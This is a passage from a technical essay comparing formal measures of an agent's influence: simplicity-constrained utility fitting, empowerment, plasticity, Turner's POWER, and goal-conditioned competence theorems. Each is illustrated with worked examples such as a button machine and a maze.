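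These comparisons exclude idle systems because their policies are too simple, not because they lack influence. They would also exclude a bulldozer with a jammed throttle that is destroying a row of houses, because "it drives straight ahead" predicts its behavior better than any goal would.

### Pairs of planner and reward

So far, the observed policy has had to be the best one under the utility function. Real systems make mistakes, and allowing for them creates another difficulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how a machine might infer people's preferences from their behaviour. People are irrational in systematic ways, so the machine has to infer both a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner produces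 that behaviour when given the reward function.

Some compatible pairs of planner and reward are absurd. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. In another, the reward is 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. A third negates that reward and has the planner take whichever action has the lowest, which would mean the person always does what they like least.

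Armstrong and Mindermann show that these pairs are among the simplest. A short program can get the policy from any compatible pair, including the one we would consider correct, by applying the pair's planner to its reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs, so the absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the correct one. They show in the same way that every compatible pair has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite reward, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

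They also argue that the correct pair is probably much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This claim is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational and by a long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory.

To define influence, we only need to know whether a system has a simple description as a goal-seeker, not what it truly wants. But the theorem is still a problem because, if any planner is allowed, the shortest compatible pair is about as long as the shortest description of the policy. Requiring a simple pair therefore amounts to requiring a simple policy. The simplest planner in the second absurd pair is also myopic, because it considers only the immediate reward for each action.

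### The choice of language

Description length depends on the programming language. Fernandez points out that description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can include an interpreter for the other. But that number can be as large as we like. For example, a language could have a single symbol for the robot's exact list of twitches, which would make the description of the contrived utility function very short.

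David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, found the same difficulty in philosophy of science. He held that the laws of nature belong to the system of truths that best combines simplicity with information. But any system becomes simple if we choose the right words. Suppose the word "F" applies to all and only the things in worlds where the system is true. We can then replace the whole system with "everything is F". Lewis therefore required that the basic words stand for natural properties, which mark real similarities between things.

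Lewis also used natural properties to rule out perverse assignments of belief and desire. Someone's behaviour may fit a basic desire for a long life. It may fit equally well a desire to live long unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis thought we should presume the more natural desire. Without a presumption like this, the Monday desire would count as simpler in a language that had a single word for it.

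In any language, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs of under 100 bits, so fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²³ ten-step policies can pass. But the choice of language affects which policies those are, and if we can choose it after seeing a policy, we can always make that policy pass. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations have short programs, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Choosing a language involves much the same judgement as deciding which outcomes matter.

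### Simplicity and narrower outcomes compared

The two kinds of repair exclude different systems. In the table, "distant outcomes" means that only the final state of the world outside the system counts, and "simple utility" means that full histories count but the utility function must be short.

| System | Distant outcomes | Simple utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plays LR on the original button machine | Fails | Passes |
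| Follows a random ten-step policy, with a printed log of its actions | Passes | Fails |
| Does nothing, beside a light that comes on half the time unless someone presses a button | Fails | Passes |
| Arranges a desert's sand in a preloaded random pattern | Passes | Fails |

Requiring utility functions to be simple addresses the main weakness of restricting them to narrower outcomes, which is that actions leave traces in the world that a utility function can reward. Byrnes's preference about air molecules, for example, takes far too long to specify to count as simple. Restricting the outcomes, in turn, excludes systems that do something simple without controlling anything beyond themselves.

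Preferring simple utility functions gives the wrong result in the desert example. The machine has a great deal of influence, but it fails the simplicity test because its pattern takes so long to describe, while a machine that swept the same sand into one heap would pass.

Requiring a simple utility function over distant outcomes would exclude the first three systems in the table, but it would also exclude the sand machine. It would still admit some idle systems. If the light stays off unless the system presses a button, a system that never presses it makes "off" certain. That outcome is an extreme point, and a preference for darkness is a very simple utility function.

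## Measuring control without picking one utility function

The methods described so far look for a utility function that fits a system's policy. Another approach measures how much difference the system's actions can make, whatever its utility function. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment.

### How much of a message reaches the light

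Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry into a later observation. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write the original definition as

empowerment = max over *p* of I(*A*₁…*A*ₙ; *O*ₙ),

where *A*₁…*A*ₙ are the next *n* actions, *O*ₙ is the observation that follows them, and *p* is a probability distribution over sequences of actions. I stands for mutual information, which is our uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome.

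In the button machine example, we count only the light as the outcome. If the system plays LL half the time and RL half the time, the light comes on with probability 0.5, so its entropy is 1 bit. Once we know the presses, the probability is 0.2 or 0.8, and the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits in either case. The presses therefore carry 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the light, and no other way of choosing them carries more. Someone using the machine to send coded messages could send about 0.28 bits per run over many runs.

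If someone cuts the machine's wires, empowerment drops to 0. This improves on the extreme-point condition, which a player at the broken machine still satisfies.

But if the outcome also records the presses, each of the four pairs leads to a different outcome, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It stays at 2 bits after someone cuts the wires. So empowerment also depends on the choice of outcomes.

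Empowerment is less sensitive to faint traces than the extreme-point condition. A printed log in which each letter is correct only 51% of the time is enough for all four policies to satisfy the extreme-point condition, but it raises empowerment by less than 0.001 bits. But faint traces can add up. With ten thousand independent copies of the log, a reader could recover each letter about 98% of the time by choosing the most common one.

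Empowerment can be infinite in an idealised world with continuous quantities and no noise, as Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. They therefore recommend fixing a resolution or a noise level and using the same one for every system being compared.

### Options that add nothing

LR and RR contribute nothing to the 0.28 bits, because both leave the light at 0.5 and so give an observer no information. A system that chose all four policies equally often would send only 0.14 bits, because it would choose LR or RR half the time.

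The same is true of any option that is a mixture of others. Suppose a system sometimes selects *h*, the even mixture of *m* and *n* from the earlier example with three outcomes. If it instead selected *m* on half of those occasions and *n* on the other half, the overall probabilities of the outcomes would stay the same, and so would their total entropy. But knowing the choice would leave less uncertainty about the outcome, because a mixture of two different lotteries has more entropy than the two have on average. The switch therefore increases the information, so a system that sends as much information as possible never uses *h*.

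So only extreme points can contribute to empowerment, but some contribute nothing. If a system can bring about *m* and *n*, its empowerment is 0.45 bits. Another lottery raises this only if its difference from the average outcome, which here is *h*, exceeds 0.45 bits. The difference between *k* and *h*, Σ *k*(*x*) log₂(*k*(*x*)/*h*(*x*)), is 0.06 bits, so *k* adds nothing even though it is an extreme point. This fits the earlier suspicion that selecting *k* is a poor sign of influence.

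### Having control and using it

The extreme-point condition tests a policy, whereas empowerment describes the connection between a system and its surroundings. A system that always plays LR, and so leaves the light to chance, has the same empowerment, 0.28 bits, as one that always plays RL. Similarly, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, even if neither leaves the garage. Abel and colleagues quote Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 thesis: "The actual controller of the agent is not considered." Takahashi and Hayashi chose this reading because they want to rate a robot's body and sensors rather than the program that runs it.

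We could try to measure only the control that a system exercises, by counting the information its own policy sends. This requires a version of empowerment for systems that respond to what they observe. Capdepuy replaced mutual information with directed information,

Σ I(*A*₁…*A*ᵢ; *O*ᵢ | *O*₁…*O*ᵢ₋₁),

which adds up what the actions so far tell us about each new observation, beyond what the earlier observations already told us. Empowerment is the largest value that any policy could achieve. Abel and colleagues also allow the set of policies to contain only the one the system follows.

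With that restriction, every deterministic policy scores 0. Anyone who knows the policy and the earlier observations can predict the next action, so the action provides no information. A system that always plays RL scores 0, while one that chooses between LL and RL by coin toss scores the full 0.28 bits. When only the light counts, the extreme-point condition gives the opposite results for these two systems.

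Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrate the difference with a footballer. A player with the ball could send it in many directions, so their potential empowerment is high. In front of an open goal, the player's wish to score leaves only one option, so their actual empowerment is much lower. But scoring is surely a use of influence. The information that a policy sends therefore isn't a measure of how much influence the system exercises, because a system that consistently pursues one aim varies its actions little.

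### Being influenced as well

Abel and colleagues also measure influence in the other direction, as the information that flows from a system's observations into its actions. They call this plasticity, and prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. They suggest that something is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment.

This would exclude the robot that twitches according to a preloaded list, because nothing it observes affects its movements. But it would also exclude the bulldozer with a jammed throttle, which destroys a row of houses without responding to its surroundings.

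Another theorem limits the sum of empowerment and plasticity over the same period, with the limit depending on how many actions and observations are possible. In one example, a mouse lives in a corridor where every room has a light and a lever. At one end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. At the other end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines the light, so the mouse can learn from it but can't control it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

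A system can still exercise control by using what it learns. The earlier system that plays the button machine twice, starting with LL, picks its second pair of presses so that the light is likely to come on exactly once. Its policy is deterministic, so it sends 0 bits. Its plasticity is 0.72 bits, because the first light determines the second pair. The system has raised the probability of the light coming on exactly once to 0.8, but neither number measures this effect.

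### Which observations to count

Researchers who use empowerment have had to choose which observations matter. Wilson and colleagues consider a maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. An agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before seeing the cue, the agent expects the same even chance of cheese or shock from either arm, so it has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. After seeing the cue, it has three, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm before seeing the cue, it can't leave, and its empowerment falls to 0. Visiting the cue changes what the agent knows but not the maze, so these figures measure how much control the agent believes it has.

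A widely used software version of the maze also shows the agent its position. Left and right then always lead to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Recording the presses on the button machine has the same effect. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations the agent has preferences about.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, where they trained systems to seek states with high empowerment. A system can score well by controlling things that don't matter, so in Crafter, a survival game, they counted only the items the system was carrying. They left out health because a system with precise control over its health would also be good at making itself ill. With this restriction, the systems learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. This suggests that seeking empowerment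 can lead to behaviour we would recognise as gaining influence, at least when people choose sensible things to count.

### From information to goals

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig published *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which compares empowerment with the power to achieve goals. They consider a robot that assists a person without knowing which goal on a given list the person has. For each goal, they ask how likely the person would be to achieve it if they tried.

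Suppose that the person is using the button machine, and that the possible goals are to have the light on and to have it off, with equal probability. The person plays RL to turn it on and LL to turn it off, and succeeds 80% of the time in either case. An observer who sees the light and assumes that the person got what they wanted will also be right 80% of the time. The light must therefore reveal at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the goal. In general, if there are *N* equally likely goals and the average failure rate is *e*, this minimum is

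log₂ *N* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*N* − 1),

where *h*(*e*) is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. If the person does no better than a random guesser would, the minimum is 0 instead.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that four quantities always come in the order shown below, with none larger than the one after it.

| Quantity, in bits | If only the light counts | If the presses count too |
|---|---|---|
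| Minimum implied by how often the person succeeds | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| What the run reveals about the goal | 0.28 | 1 |
| What the person's actions carry into the run | 0.28 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0.28 | 2 |

Recording the presses raises every number except the one based on success, which stays the same because the goals still concern only the light.

Empowerment can also be high when the person can't achieve any of their goals. In one of the paper's examples, a person has four goals and three steps in which to act. One version of the robot lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step. This gives them 8³ = 512 possible sequences, so empowerment is 9 bits, but the switches have no effect on the goals. Another version lets the person achieve whichever goal they have, and empowerment is only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them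 the switches instead of letting them achieve their goal.

How much an observer can learn about the goal from a run isn't a reliable measure of control either. Suppose someone swaps the results of two requests, so that asking for A produces the result of asking for B, and vice versa. An observer who knows about the swap can still tell what the requester wanted, even though the requester never gets it.

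The quantities also disagreed in a test on 50,000 randomly generated states, divided into groups of 50. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 58% of the groups. Revelation and the minimum based on success agreed in 42%. Every outcome in this test was a possible goal, so useless switches could not have caused the disagreement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that none of the four quantities measures how much control a person actually exerted.

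### Average value over many goals

Turner's measure of power replaces a list of goals with a probability distribution over reward functions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines it as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the system's current state, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state, and *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the system could expect from then on, including *R*(*s*). The reward at each step counts γ times as much as the reward at the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1. E is the average over random reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the system can no longer influence, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

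If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the system can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

We can do a similar calculation for one run of the button machine by giving "on" and "off" each a random utility between 0 and 1. On average, the better outcome has utility 2/3 and the worse one 1/3, so the best policy at the working machine achieves 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. At the broken machine, every policy achieves 0.5. But if the presses also count, so that each of the eight histories gets its own random utility, the best policy at the broken machine achieves 0.71 on average, more than the 0.6 at the working machine when only the light counts.

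Like empowerment, POWER doesn't increase when mixtures are added, because a mixture can't be better than the best of its parts. But the two measures differ on *k*. If *a* and *b* are worth about the same and *c* is worth more, *k* is the best available lottery, so having it as an option raises the average.

POWER also depends heavily on which rewards are likely. If the only possible reward function gives a reward for being dead, the dead state has the highest POWER. Turner therefore compared states across every way of rearranging the rewards. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the definition, one state has more power than another for most distributions if more rearrangements give it higher POWER than the other state than give it lower POWER.

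Like empowerment, POWER doesn't depend on what a system actually does. It is calculated as if the system will follow the best policy for whatever reward it has, so a machine that does nothing has as much POWER as an active one in the same state.

### Serving goals that someone else chose

We can test whether a system can use its control by giving it different goals and seeing how it responds. Suppose we ask a player to turn the light on or to keep it off, and only the light matters. The player can respond to each request with one of four pairs of presses, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 deterministic ways to respond to both. Only one of these, RL for "on" and LL for "off", is optimal for both requests.

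All 16 would still have a contrived utility function if the function could depend on the request and the presses. For any policy, we can find a goal that it serves perfectly if we choose the goal after seeing the policy, but it is much harder for one policy to serve a whole list of goals that someone chose beforehand.

Serving enough goals requires knowledge of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study systems that take a goal as an input and act on it. They don't assume that these systems satisfy the VNM axioms, only that they are competent: for every goal in a large class, the chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Some of the goals have up to *n* stages. They prove that anyone who knows how such a system responds to these goals can work out the probability *P* of each possible change in the environment, with an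 error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the system choices between incompatible goals. Suppose the button machine resets after every run and the system has to play RL ten times. It must first commit to making the light come on either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent system chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 7 or less and "at most *k*" when *k* is 8 or more. The switch between 7 and 8 shows that the light comes on roughly three quarters of the time or slightly more. Longer goals give more accurate estimates. If *P* is 0.8 and the goals have up to 101 stages, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect system and at most 0.08 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could.

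These goals can include the system's own actions without making the theorem vacuous, because the system doesn't choose the goals. But the theorem is vacuous for myopic goals, which concern only the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't set any useful limits on the probabilities by watching a system that is optimal for every such goal. If a player prefers one button to another, for instance, the chances of success could be 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01. This supports Kosoy's view that a concept of agent should exclude myopic systems.

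Two papers reach similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the result also applies to less general systems. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that systems perform well on average and allows them to randomise.

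Nayebi's proof uses bets. If an event has a probability of 0.8, a system that bets against it wins 0.2 of the time instead of 0.8, losing 75% of its possible success. If its average loss on such bets is 5%, it can make the wrong bet at most once in 15 times. Bets close to 50–50 reveal little, because the wrong bet wins almost as often as the right one. Nayebi also proves that a system that can't see the full state of its environment needs memory to do well. If two different pasts look the same at present but require opposite bets, the system must remember which one occurred.

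An agent can know how its world works without having any influence over it, however. Competence in these theorems is relative to the best possible result. At the broken button machine, nobody can control the light with a chance of success above 0.5, so every player does as well as possible. Nayebi rules out a world like this by assuming that, in at least one state, the choice of action affects what happens next. A test of influence would also need to include the actual chances of success, which are 0.8 for either request at the working machine.

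Even a measure based on those chances can credit a system for things that would have happened anyway. A system given the goal "the sun rises tomorrow" will almost certainly succeed. As a partial remedy, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often the same runs would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. The button machine's player succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a randomly picked goal. If every goal on the list would come true anyway, both rates are 100% and the player gets no credit.

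### What the list of goals brings in

Measured control still depends largely on the choice of goals, as it did before on the choice of outcomes. Suppose a twitching robot has a remote control that can make it perform any sequence of twitches. The robot serves every goal perfectly if the goals are all sequences of twitches, but it probably serves none if they concern anything outside the robot. Likewise, a machine that could arrange a desert's sand in any pattern would score nothing if none of the goals involved sand.

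Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that a different list would give different numbers. Nayebi makes a similar point about knowledge: a system can perform well without tracking distinctions that none of its tests depend on. If the tests are badly chosen, a system can even pass by always giving the same answer, for example when the same bet is nearly always right.

A list of goals has an advantage over a contrived utility function, because we can write the list before we see any system and then use it for all of them. Someone who thinks the list leaves out something important can say so without knowing how any particular system behaves.

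Many influential things can't be given goals from a list. We can give a person or a chess program a different goal, but not a flood or the bulldozer with the jammed throttle. We could measure what a driver could do with the bulldozer if its throttle worked, but then we would be measuring a different machine. The jammed bulldozer still destroyed a row of houses, and to count that as influence we would have to compare the street with how it would have looked if the bulldozer had never started.
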